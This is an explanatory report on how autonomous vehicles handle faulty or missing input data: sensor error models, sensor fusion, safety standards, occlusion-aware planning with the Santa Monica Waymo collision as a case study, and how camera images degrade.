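# Input-data faults in autonomous systems: occlusion, failing sensors and false information from other machines

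## What is an input-data fault?

An input-data fault is any condition that leaves a machine's perception system with missing, wrong, late or false data. Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots perceive their surroundings only through their sensors and, increasingly, through data that other machines send by radio. The fault may start in the surroundings (fog scatters a laser beam, a parked van hides a child), in the sensor (a lens cracks), or in another machine (a nearby car reports an obstacle that isn't there).

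### From the sensor to the brakes

Engineers commonly describe an automated vehicle as a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, as *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) does. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) divides the work more finely. Perception turns raw images, distances and echoes into objects, lane markings and free space. Localisation estimates where the vehicle is. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go, planning picks a path among them, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. All of these stages work on data that came from the sensors. A human driver who is watching the road can catch a bad detection, but Goelles and colleagues point out that this responsibility passes to the vehicle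 from level 3 of the industry's automation scale upward.

Iqbal and colleagues trace how one small fault affects each later stage of a self-driving car's software. The alignment between the car's camera and its LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light) slips by one degree, and nobody notices. At 100 metres, this produces a sideways error of 100 × tan 1°, or about 1.75 metres. The perception software may then match the pedestrian in the camera image to the wrong group of LiDAR points. Because the two sensors appear to agree, the tracking software reports the pedestrian's position with a small margin of error. The prediction software uses the same margin, and the planner accepts a gap in traffic that is too risky. The geometry is exact, but the rest of the example is reasoned, not tested by experiment. It fits the broader conclusion of *A Survey on Sensor Failures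 in Autonomous Vehicles* (Matos, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 108 publications and describes sensor failures as a cause of wrong decisions by vehicle controllers.

The sensors differ in what they measure. Three of them are exteroceptive, meaning they measure the system's surroundings. A camera records how much light falls on each pixel, so the system has to infer distance. LiDAR measures distance directly by timing a light pulse. If the pulse takes time τ to go out and return, the range is R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and also measures how fast an object approaches or recedes, but it resolves angles less sharply.

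Other sensors measure the machine's own motion. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains accelerometers and gyroscopes and delivers 100 to 1,000 readings a second. Wheel sensors count rotations, which give distance only if the tyres grip and their radius is known. Satellite navigation systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS, fit neither group because the receiver uses outside signals to compute the machine's own position. Under open sky, a standard receiver is accurate to within 2 to 5 metres.

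### What a bad measurement looks like

A simple model covers most of what can go wrong with a single reading at time t:

z(t) = x(t) + b(t) + n(t) + g(t)

Here z is the reading and x is the true value. The bias b is an error that persists from one reading to the next, and the noise n varies randomly around zero. The gross error g is nearly always zero but occasionally very large. Iqbal and colleagues classify sensor errors in much the same way, as random errors, systematic errors and event-like anomalies that the environment triggers.

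Noise, bias and gross errors need separate treatment because averaging affects each differently. Suppose a LiDAR measures the distance to a wall 50 metres away, with noise of 3 centimetres and a bias of 10 centimetres. Averaging 100 independent readings divides the noise by the square root of 100, which leaves 3 millimetres. The bias is still 10 centimetres, even though the average now looks extremely precise. If a few of the pulses bounce off raindrops two metres from the sensor, those gross errors pull the average far from the true distance, so it makes sense to discard them.

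The common fault patterns follow from the model, except for a few where the reading no longer depends on the current state of the world.

| Pattern | In terms of the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | no z(t) arrives | a LiDAR sends an empty point cloud |
| Noisy | n(t) spreads more widely | an ageing light detector adds spurious points |
| Biased | b(t) is constant and not zero | a radar points slightly to the left of its assumed direction |
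| Drifting | b(t) changes slowly | a sensor's calibration shifts as it warms up |
| Stuck | z(t) repeats an old value | a camera sends the same frame again and again |
| Delayed | z(t) describes x at an earlier time | a radar's target list arrives late |
| Fabricated | a sender chooses z(t) freely | another car reports a vehicle that does not exist |

By Iqbal and colleagues' figures, a timing error of 10 milliseconds at 30 metres per second displaces an object by 0.3 metres. That can be enough to stop the software from matching the object across two sensors. Occlusion, where one object blocks a sensor's view of another, is an unusual entry in the "missing" row because the LiDAR measures the side of the parked van correctly and lacks only a reading for the child behind it.

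A fault's duration is separate from its pattern. A permanent fault stays until someone repairs the part or restarts the process, while a transient fault occurs and then disappears. An intermittent fault comes and goes. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example of a component that is about to break down. Intermittent faults are awkward to handle. *Development of an Autonomous Driving Vehicle for Garbage Collection in Residential Areas* describes a vehicle that its engineers wanted to stop at once if even one sensor ceased to deliver data. But connections sometimes dropped briefly and then recovered, with nothing wrong in the sensor, so the engineers made the vehicle stop only after data had been missing for a set period. Lengthening this period prevents more unnecessary stops but lets the vehicle drive for longer without the sensor's data.

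A silent fault occurs when a sensor's output is wrong but still looks valid, so nothing reports an error. It is harder to notice than a sensor that stops sending data, because the software can detect missing data. For instance, LED traffic lights flicker too fast for the eye to see, and a camera with a short exposure can capture the light while it is off. The image is sharp and correctly exposed, but the signal in it is dark. Similarly, a satellite signal that has bounced off a building can pass the receiver's ordinary checks on signal strength and satellite geometry, yet make the vehicle's calculated position wrong by metres.

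The perception software's confidence score is also not enough to identify an input-data fault. Viktor (2026), in *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, cautions that a neural network's confidence score is not automatically a calibrated probability, and that a low score does not by itself indicate a failing sensor.

### Combining several sensors

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings or of the machine's position. Designers can merge the raw measurements, the features that a neural network extracts from each sensor's data, or the lists of objects produced separately for each sensor. Merging raw measurements keeps the most information but requires precise alignment in space and time. Merging object lists works better when alignment is moderately off, but it loses detail that shows up only when the sensors' data are viewed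 together.

Redundancy means giving a machine more than one way to get the same information, so that it can keep working if it loses one. A second identical camera helps if the first one breaks, but it does little against low sun, which blinds both. To handle low sun, a designer adds a sensor that works on different physics, such as radar. Aviation has long relied on duplicated sensors, but Goelles and colleagues observe that cost limits how much redundancy manufacturers can build into cars.

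The benefit of redundant sensors depends on their failing independently. Suppose each of two sensors misses a given obstacle one time in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors fail together one time in 10,000. If a common-cause fault, meaning a single cause that blinds both sensors, also occurs one time in 1,000, the joint failure rate rises to about 11 in 10,000. Improving either sensor on its own will barely reduce that rate.

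*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard usually called ISO 26262, defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements from a single event or root cause. One of its examples shows how such a failure can defeat a cross-check. A system compares two temperature sensors and shuts down safely if their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong in the same direction by a similar amount, the difference stays under 5 °C and the check passes.

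Much fusion software, especially for localisation and tracking, builds on the Kalman filter, a method that alternates between two steps. It first predicts the present state from the previous one, and then corrects the prediction by a weighted share of the difference between the new measurement and the predicted value. That difference is the residual. For a single quantity measured directly, the correction is:

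new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance (the squared typical error) that the filter assigns to its prediction, and R is the variance it assigns to the sensor. Suppose the filter predicts that the car ahead is 50 metres away, with P = 4, and the radar reads 52 metres, with R = 1. Then K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 51.6 metres, with a variance of (1 − K) × P = 0.8.

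Suppose the true value is 52 metres, but the radar has an undetected bias of 8 metres and reads 60. The filter moves its estimate to 58 metres. The estimate's variance is again 0.8, because the formula for the variance uses P and R but not the reading. The estimate is now 6 metres off, although the variance implies a typical error of about 0.9 metres. A separate test on the residual could raise an alarm, but the basic filter does not include one.

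### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, though everyday speech uses the words almost interchangeably. ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause something to fail, an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one, and a failure as the end of an intended behaviour caused by a fault. A worn laser diode in a LiDAR is a fault, and the weak or absent returns it produces are errors. The LiDAR has failed when it can no longer detect cars at the distance its designers promised.

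Which term applies also depends on the level of the system being described. ISO explains in its guidelines to the standard that a failure of a component is a fault of the larger system that contains it. The failed LiDAR is therefore a fault of the car's perception system. Only some failures of the larger system become hazards, and only when the circumstances allow them to contribute to an accident.

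ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. Failures caused by fog fit poorly within that scope, because a LiDAR in fog may fail to detect a truck ahead even though every part is working as designed.

A second standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers this case. It addresses the risk from functional insufficiencies, meaning an inadequate specification or equipment that does not perform well enough for the situation. In its terms, the LiDAR's limited range in fog is a performance insufficiency, and the fog is the triggering condition that exposes it.

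The boundary between the two standards is less clear than their definitions suggest. Goelles and colleagues sorted sensor faults into seven classes and placed only one, defective internal parts, mainly under ISO 26262. They assigned the other six to the specification that preceded ISO 21448: damage to the sensor's cover, layers of dirt or ice, mounting problems, security attacks, bad environmental conditions, and crosstalk from other sensors. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) put a misaligned sensor mainly under ISO 26262, whereas Goelles and colleagues put it under the ISO 21448 predecessor. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues accept, however, that miscalibration caused by ageing could fall under either standard.

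The distinction matters to a manufacturer, who can replace a worn part but cannot control the weather and may have to restrict where and when the vehicle drives. It makes much less difference to the planner, which receives the same thinned-out point cloud in both cases. Possenti and colleagues therefore follow perception researchers in using "fault" for external conditions as well as sensor defects. The rest of this report uses the word in the same way.

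### A classification by origin

Possenti and colleagues reviewed the literature on camera, LiDAR and radar faults and grouped the faults by root cause. They also released a toolkit of 94 routines that insert these faults into recorded driving data. The last three columns give the number of routines for each sensor.

| Category | Example | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | a worn laser diode shortens a LiDAR's range | 15 | 8 | 3 |
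| Environmental | mud on the protective window blocks part of the view | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | a tilted radar shifts every object to one side | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | lost data packets leave a hole in the point cloud | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Synergistic | moisture enters a cracked lens, and the condensation scatters light | 3 | 3 | 3 |

"Software" covers only the code inside the sensor. A neural network that misclassifies a cyclist as a signpost has made a perception error, which is outside the scheme. "Synergistic" faults are interactions between two or more faults of different kinds. Possenti and colleagues derived these combinations by pairing single faults from the other categories, so their list contains plausible combinations but is not evidence of how often they occur. The same physical influence can also cause faults in two categories. Heat, for example, causes a hardware fault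 if it deforms a sensor's packaging and a calibration fault if it gradually shifts the sensor's measurements.

The grouping is useful because redundancy handles some categories of fault better than others. Low sun blinds a camera but doesn't affect the radar's range measurements, so fusion still works reasonably well. With a calibration fault, each sensor appears to work, but their measurements put the same object in different places, and giving one sensor less weight does not correct the geometry. A frozen or late frame is already faulty before fusion begins. Possenti and colleagues argue from the structure of these faults that redundancy alone may not be enough and that vehicles need separate fault diagnosis, but they did not test a fusion system.

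Their toolkit is meant to make such tests possible. It works on Boreas, a public set of driving recordings. Most faults come in four grades, from mild to extreme. A fault lasts for a run of frames, and a label on each frame records what went wrong, in which part of the sensor and how badly. The delay routine, for example, returns a frame that is one, two, four or eight frames old. For a camera taking ten frames a second, the longest delay is 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second covers 24 metres.

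A researcher can run the same object detector on the clean and the corrupted recordings and compare the scores. The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP, which runs from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Raising the confidence threshold for reporting an object tends to increase precision and reduce recall. Average precision summarises precision and recall across all thresholds for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over classes such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A detection counts as correct only if its position is close enough to the object's true position. Because mAP is an average over many scenes, it can fall by only a few points even when the detector misses a pedestrian the vehicle needed to avoid.

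Scores from the toolkit would also need to be read with some caution. Some routines use a physical formula. For example, a radar that loses a fraction f of its antenna elements loses −20 log₁₀(1 − f) decibels of gain, so losing half of them reduces gain by about 6 decibels. Many other severity settings are rules of thumb, and Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated any of the grades against measurements from degraded sensors. They advise reading results as evidence of how sensitive a system is to a fault, not as safety figures.

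By design, the classification also leaves out satellite navigation, IMUs and wheel sensors, and therefore all the faults that make a machine misjudge its position on its map. The survey by Matos and colleagues does cover GNSS and IMUs, and lists clock errors, atmospheric signal delays, reflections and uncertain satellite orbits among the sources of GNSS error. The classification's five categories don't cover objects hidden behind others either, since every sensor involved may be working perfectly.

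Data from other vehicles and robots is also missing, and a digital signature on a message does not solve that problem. Iqbal and colleagues note that authentication does not guarantee that the content is true, because a compromised or malfunctioning sender can broadcast a plausible but incorrect state.

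## How does a machine plan around what it cannot see?

A parked van can hide a child from a car even when the car's sensors are working, which is dangerous if the software assumes that an area is empty because nothing was detected there. Mud on a lens also blocks the view, but it moves with the sensor, while the area hidden behind a van changes shape as the car drives past.

Several crashes of driverless cars have involved blind areas. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three crashes involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In October 2023 a city bus in San Francisco hid a car that the robotaxi then hit. In February 2024 a truck in the same city hid a cyclist, and that April an SUV in Phoenix hid a car turning left. All three crashes caused only minor injuries, and the crash reports assign no blame.

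Occlusion can be partial or full. If only a child's head shows above another car's bonnet, the detector has to recognise a pedestrian from partial data. It may report her with low confidence or put her in the wrong place, and better perception software can help with that. If a van hides her completely, no detector can find her in that frame, and safety depends on how the autonomous car drives.

An occupancy grid distinguishes empty space from unseen space. The software divides the ground around the vehicle into small cells and traces each laser pulse across them. It marks the cells the pulse crossed as free, the cell where it hit something as occupied, and the cells behind that as unknown. Many grids store the probability p that something fills a cell as log(p / (1 − p)), so the software can update it by adding or subtracting a number for each new reading. An unseen cell starts at p = 0.5,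 but contradictory readings can also bring a cell to 0.5, so a single probability doesn't show whether the sensor has never observed the cell or has observed it with conflicting results. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes an earlier design that avoids this problem by using separate layers for objects, object-free space and unobservable space. The planner in that design avoids a cell if any layer predicts that something will occupy it.

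### How fast is safe for a given view?

A car travelling at speed v covers v·t metres during its reaction time t and then another v²/(2a) metres while it brakes at a constant rate a. Its stopping distance is therefore:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

An automated car on a dry road might plausibly react in 0.3 seconds and brake at 7 m/s². It would then need 6.4 metres to stop from 17 mph and 12.3 metres from 25 mph. The total nearly doubles, although the speed rises by less than half, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

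The same equation gives the highest speed at which a car can stop within the distance it can see. Rearranged as a quadratic in v, it has one positive solution:

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a·d)

| Clear view ahead | Highest safe speed, braking at 7 m/s² | Highest safe speed, braking at 4 m/s² (slippery road) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 14.6 mph | 11.7 mph |
| 10 m | 22.2 mph | 17.5 mph |
| 20 m | 33.0 mph | 25.7 mph |
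| 40 m | 48.4 mph | 37.4 mph |

These speeds are safe against something stationary just beyond the edge of the view, such as a broken-down car over the brow of a hill. A hidden pedestrian is harder to plan for because she can enter the road much closer to the car than that edge. A driver on a straight street may see 100 metres of clear lane and still have only 6 metres to stop when a child runs out between two cars.

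### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It draws on video from the car and a school camera. The car was driving north at 17 mph, and five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, moved towards its front and crossed the road quickly behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

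Early reports placed the girl behind a double-parked SUV. That phrase comes from the notice that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, issued when it opened its own investigation five days after the crash. The NTSB's later description, of a queue at a stop sign, is based on video. It also fits Waymo's crash report, which mentions vehicles stopped in the opposing lane and is reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026).

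Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph carries more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph. But the post doesn't give the response time used in the model or the distance at which the car first detected her. *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child* (Wessling, 2026) notes that the claim is hard to verify because Waymo has not released a video.

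Waymo's post doesn't name the model, but Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, interprets the company's argument as following its NIEON model (non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict). In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues estimate this driver's response time from how quickly the danger becomes apparent. The simulated driver then brakes increasingly hard, up to 8.3 m/s², or brakes and swerves. This is a demanding standard for emergency reactions. In simulations of 16 conflicts from real fatal crashes, the model driver prevented 10 collisions and Waymo's software prevented 12.

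The model driver, however, does what the Waymo car did before the conflict began, including driving at the same speed. If Waymo used NIEON here, the attentive human was also driving at 17 mph past the queue, and the comparison covers only what happened after the girl appeared. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not test the precautions that keep a driver out of a conflict, among which they list "managing occlusions."

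Koopman, a long-standing researcher on self-driving car safety, objects that a child stepping out between vehicles at school drop-off is an ordinary event, and that a careful driver would have slowed down before seeing her. NHTSA's investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), is examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the young pedestrians around. It also covers whether the car obeyed speed limits and how it responded after the impact.

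Based on Waymo's own numbers, a car traveling at 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped before reaching the girl, if it had first seen her from the same distance and reacted and braked equally well. Under constant braking, the drop in the square of the speed is proportional to the braking distance. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph is a drop of 17² − 6² = 253, while a full stop from 15 mph takes only 15² = 225. This holds for any reaction time and braking rate, though it relies on Waymo's rounded speeds.

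The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car was probably speeding moments before, but it could have reached 17 mph without breaking either limit. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, the car would have first seen the girl about 6 metres after the zone ended and about 6 metres before impact. Accelerating from 15 to 17 mph over those first 6 metres takes only about 1 m/s², which is quite normal for a car that has recently turned out of a junction. The car's speed log would show whether it was speeding in the 15-mph zone.

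As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have published a finding on the cause. NHTSA opened another query in November, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, but it concerns school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo (2026) has introduced ReD, a newer model of a careful human driver, which it says can also represent slowing down in anticipation. Simulating the Santa Monica approach with ReD, starting well before the girl appeared, would answer Koopman better than the 14-mph figure does. The benchmark would still be Waymo's own, since *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) discloses that the company employed several of the researchers who developed the model.

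### Planning for the worst case

One way to build in caution is to assume that every blind area contains a road user and to work out everywhere that road user could go. Engineers call the result a reachable set. Koschi and Althoff are among the researchers who have extended such predictions to hidden traffic. The version by Orzechowski and colleagues works as follows:

1. The software draws the boundary of what the sensors can see and overlays it on a map of the lanes. It keeps only the places where a hidden vehicle with right of way could enter the car's path.
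2. At each such place it puts one imaginary vehicle. Its position, heading and speed are ranges instead of single values, for instance any speed from zero to the maximum.
3. It calculates where the vehicle could be at each later moment. If acceleration never exceeds a_max, a vehicle with a known starting state stays inside a circle that moves forward at the initial speed and has radius ½·a_max·t². The software widens this area to cover all the starting states, then removes any part that the vehicle could reach only by leaving its lane or exceeding the maximum speed.
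4. It checks the car's planned path against this area. The path consists of a short stretch of normal driving followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and the car may use it only if both parts stay clear.

Suppose the speed limit on a side street is 50 km/h and the designers allow for 10% speeding. A car hidden at the edge of the view could be travelling at 15.3 metres per second. Two seconds later, it might be anywhere from its starting point to 31 metres down the lane. The planner needs only one imaginary vehicle per lane, because a real one hidden further back could not get ahead of it.

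The safety argument is inductive. The car starts with a verified emergency manoeuvre and proceeds only if the next stretch also ends with one available. If the planner finds no such path, the car carries out the manoeuvre it verified in the previous cycle. The proof depends on an accurate map, reliable detection of everything in view and correct limits on what hidden road users can do.

### Would such a car ever move?

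The obvious objection is that worst-case assumptions would paralyse a car in traffic. Consider a row of parked cars with a gap of w metres between them and the path of the moving car. A child running at speed u comes into view as she passes the side of the parked cars and enters the path w/u seconds later. Since she could appear at any point along the row, the only way to be sure of not driving into her is to be at rest by then. The car takes t + v/a seconds to stop, so its speed must satisfy:

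v ≤ a·(w/u − t)

For a gap of 1 metre and a child running at 3 metres per second, the limit is 0.23 metres per second, or half a mile per hour. If the car moves over to leave 2 metres, the limit rises to about 6 mph. If the planner also assumes that the child walks at 1.5 metres per second, the limit rises to about 16 mph.

The result depends heavily on how hidden road users are assumed to behave, and researchers usually respond by limiting the behaviour they consider. Orzechowski and colleagues exclude states that are physically impossible and those, such as extreme speeding, in which the other driver would be to blame. Nyberg and colleagues promise to avoid collisions with hidden road users who follow the rules. These limits let the car move, but they narrow the guarantee. A planner that assumes pedestrians cross only at crossings, or only at walking pace, would have offered no guarantee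 for the girl in Santa Monica, who crossed quickly in the middle of the block.

A planner can also let the car drive faster, without weakening its assumptions, by remembering what it saw earlier. If the car saw that the nearest 30 metres of a side street were empty one second ago, and a van then blocked the view, a vehicle travelling at 15.3 metres per second can't yet have reached the nearest 14 metres or so. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) applies this idea in software that keeps an imaginary vehicle only if it could have stayed out of sight in the earlier frames while obeying the map and its physical limits.

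Looking ahead also helps. The planner by Nyberg and colleagues builds a tree of possible paths and scores each one assuming that nobody emerges, but it discards any branch that lacks a safe way out if somebody does. They simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 metres to 15. The car starts at 14 m/s and has a target speed of 15 m/s, but it brakes at no more than 5 m/s², so by the sight-distance formula it must slow to about 11 m/s.

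One small test compared three planners. The first ignored hidden objects, kept its speed and could not stop for a stationary car behind the crest. In the second, a separate safety filter checked the planned path against possible hidden cars. The filter did nothing for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a car was there. When the road was clear, the vehicle then accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again. The third, the full planner, slowed down early, needed no emergency intervention on the clear road and could still stop for the hidden car. The test was in one dimension and assumed perfect detection of everything in view, but it suggests that much of the jerky driving people expect from worst-case methods comes from applying the check too late. This matters for designs such as *OcclusionCBF* (2026), a safety filter that engineers can attach to any controller, including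 one that takes no account of hidden traffic.

A car at a blind junction can also edge forward to improve its view. Suppose its sensor is 4 metres short of the corner of a parked van and 2 metres to the side of it, and the lane it wants to cross lies 3 metres beyond the corner. By similar triangles, it can see 2 × 7/4 = 3.5 metres along that lane. After it creeps forward 3 metres, it can see 2 × 4/1 = 8 metres. However, the front of the car usually sticks out ahead of the roof sensors, so it gets close to the crossing traffic before the sensors have a clear view. Another vehicle with a better view could report what it sees, but sharing data introduces other errors.

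### Planning over probabilities

Worst-case methods treat a hidden child as equally possible outside a school and on a motorway. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) makes use of the difference. It is a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world, and updates it after each action and observation:

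new belief(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, action) × belief(s)

The sum gives the probability that the world has moved to the new state s′, taking into account each possible earlier state s. Multiplying by P(o | s′) then gives more weight to states in which the observation o is more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is standing behind a van. The car moves forward, sees half of the hidden area and finds it empty. If she was equally likely to be in either half, the probability that she is behind the van falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5.3%.

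The planner then picks the actions with the lowest expected penalty over time. If slowing down adds 3 seconds and the designers treat a collision as equivalent to 100,000 seconds of delay, the car should slow whenever doing so cuts the chance of a collision by more than 3 in 100,000. Edging forward needs no special rule, since the model already accounts for the value of a better view. But the car's caution depends on the penalty the designers choose for a collision and on estimated probabilities.

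Nyberg and colleagues point out that the computation also grows very quickly with the number of continuous quantities, and that practical solvers rely on random samples, which handle rare events badly. If a pedestrian steps out on one pass in 10,000 and the solver draws 500 possible futures at random, there is a 95% chance that none of them includes her, in which case the car would plan as if she could not be there. Developers can sample more of the dangerous cases, but they have to know which ones to add. For this reason, Nyberg and colleagues use the likely future to choose an efficient path and keep the worst case as a condition that every path must meet.

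### Clues from visible traffic

Other road users can reveal what the sensors miss. If a car in the next lane brakes at a crossing for no visible reason, its driver may have seen a pedestrian. Suppose the chance of a hidden pedestrian is 5%, and drivers brake there 80% of the time when a pedestrian is crossing and 10% of the time otherwise. Once the car in the next lane brakes, the chance rises to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%.

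Neural networks can learn such patterns from recorded traffic. *Scene Informer* (2023) places anchor points in the hidden areas and estimates for each one whether a road user is there and where it would go next. When the researchers altered the recorded movements of visible vehicles, its predictions for the hidden areas changed to match. In tests with a limited view, its best predicted paths ended on average 2.37 metres closer to the true position than those of a standard trajectory predictor, though this does not guarantee accuracy for any particular blind spot. Covering the hidden area with anchors also tends to produce many near-duplicate predictions, and *Don't double it* (2026) points out that these add to the planner's computing load. Its network distinguishes hidden cars, cyclists and pedestrians, which matters because they move differently.

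The movement of other vehicles would have been of little use as a clue in Santa Monica, because those in the opposite lane were already stopped at a stop sign and their drivers had no reason to brake for the girl. The setting was the useful evidence. NHTSA's notice mentions other children and a crossing guard nearby, during drop-off hours and within two blocks of a school. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports Koopman's view that a careful driver would have slowed down or chosen another route in that setting. A probabilistic planner can do the same only if it estimates a higher chance of a hidden child near a school during drop-off hours.

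## How do glare, dirt and broken parts corrupt a camera image?

A camera can fail to show a pedestrian standing in plain view. Low sun may wash out the part of the image where she appears, or water on the lens may smear her into the background. Both faults are silent because the image still arrives on time and in the right format.

Much of the research on these faults starts from a list by Francesco Secci and Andrea Ceccarelli of the University of Florence. The fuller version of their work, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020), describes how each part of a car's front camera could fail, what would cause the failure and what the image would then look like. Engineers call this procedure a failure mode and effects analysis. It normally ends by ranking the failures by risk, but Ceccarelli and Secci lacked the data to do so credibly,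 so they listed the 26 kinds of failure alphabetically, with no indication of which ones drivers are likely to meet.

### From the lens to the finished image

The lens focuses light onto the image sensor. If flying gravel scratches or cracks the lens, the same lines appear in every image. If the lens slips out of focus, or the mechanism that steadies it against vibration breaks, the whole image blurs. A sharp drop in the outside temperature can cause condensation, which puts halos in the image, and ice can cover the lens completely. Sunlight reflecting between the glass elements produces flare, a line of coloured spots that can hide what lies behind them. A jammed shutter or iris lets in the wrong amount of light, and in extreme cases the image is entirely black or white.

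Dirt on the outer lens is far too close to be in focus, so it often leaves only a soft, faint shadow on the image. Light from each point in the scene enters through the whole opening of the lens, and a speck 1 millimetre wide in front of an opening 3 millimetres wide blocks only about a ninth of it. A water drop does more harm because it also bends the light and sends it to the wrong place on the sensor. Wiping the lens removes both, but dirt inside the lens may stay there until a technician opens it.

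The camera body, behind the lens, protects the electronics. Water or an electrical overload inside it will probably stop the images altogether, which software can easily detect.

The light then passes through a colour filter. The sensor's millions of light-sensitive cells, called photosites, measure only brightness, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of colour filters known as a Bayer filter. Each block of four photosites has two green filters, one red and one blue. If the Bayer filter is faulty, the image has the wrong colours, but the shapes in it don't change.

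The image sensor converts light into electric charge and then into numbers. A dead photosite leaves a black dot. A fault called banding adds parallel stripes, which show up most in dark areas. Dust on the sensor leaves small round shadows. A LiDAR's laser can also damage a camera's sensor and leave bright lines across the image, but Ceccarelli and Secci consider this very rare.

Finally, a chip called the image signal processor (ISP) turns the numbers into a picture. It estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels, reduces noise, sharpens edges and corrects the distortions of the lens. The chip can still deliver an image when one of these steps fails. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts (chromatic aberration), and if the ISP doesn't correct this, purple and other coloured fringes appear along the edges of objects. If it doesn't correct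 the distortion of a wide-angle lens, nearby cars and people appear with the wrong proportions.

Motion blur and lost frames are not on the list, but both matter in a moving car. While the shutter is open, the image of a moving object slides across the sensor by this many pixels:

smear = f·v·t / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels, v is the object's sideways speed, t is the exposure time and Z is the distance. If f is 1,000 and the camera needs a 20-millisecond exposure at dusk, a pedestrian running across the road at 3 metres per second, 10 metres away, smears over 6 pixels. If the car is turning at 30 degrees per second, everything in view smears over about 10 pixels, however far away it is.

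A shorter exposure reduces the smear but makes the image noisier. Photons arrive at random, so if a photosite collects N of them on average, its count varies by about √N from one frame to the next. Cutting the exposure to a quarter therefore halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

A lost frame, like a delayed one, leaves the software working from an older view. A frozen frame can be more misleading. Software can estimate how fast the vehicle is approaching the car ahead from how quickly that car grows in the image. In a frozen image the car doesn't grow, so the software may calculate that the gap is steady.

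### Why glare and fog do different damage

Each photosite can hold only a limited amount of charge, and the number it produces has a maximum. In simplified form:

reading = min(k·L·t, M)

L is the brightness of that point in the scene, t is the exposure time, k is a constant for the camera and M is the highest possible reading. Suppose M is 4,095. On an unlimited scale, haze lit by low sun would read 20,000 and a lorry in front of the haze would read 6,000. The camera records both as 4,095, an effect called saturation, so the lorry disappears from the image. Later processing cannot recover it, because an empty road would have produced the same numbers.

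If the camera cut its exposure to a fifth, the haze would read 4,000 and the lorry 1,200, but a pedestrian in the shade would drop from 50 to 10 and might be lost in the noise. High-dynamic-range cameras combine several exposures to record a wider range of brightness, but that range is still limited.

Fog works differently. Its droplets scatter some of an object's light away before it reaches the camera, and they scatter daylight into the camera from every point along the way. Airborne dust has much the same effect. If the fog is uniform, contrast falls exponentially with distance d:

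C(d) = C₀·e^(−βd)

C₀ is the object's contrast with its background when seen from close up, and β is how strongly the fog scatters light. The formula is called Koschmieder's law, after Harald Koschmieder, who published it in 1924. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility.

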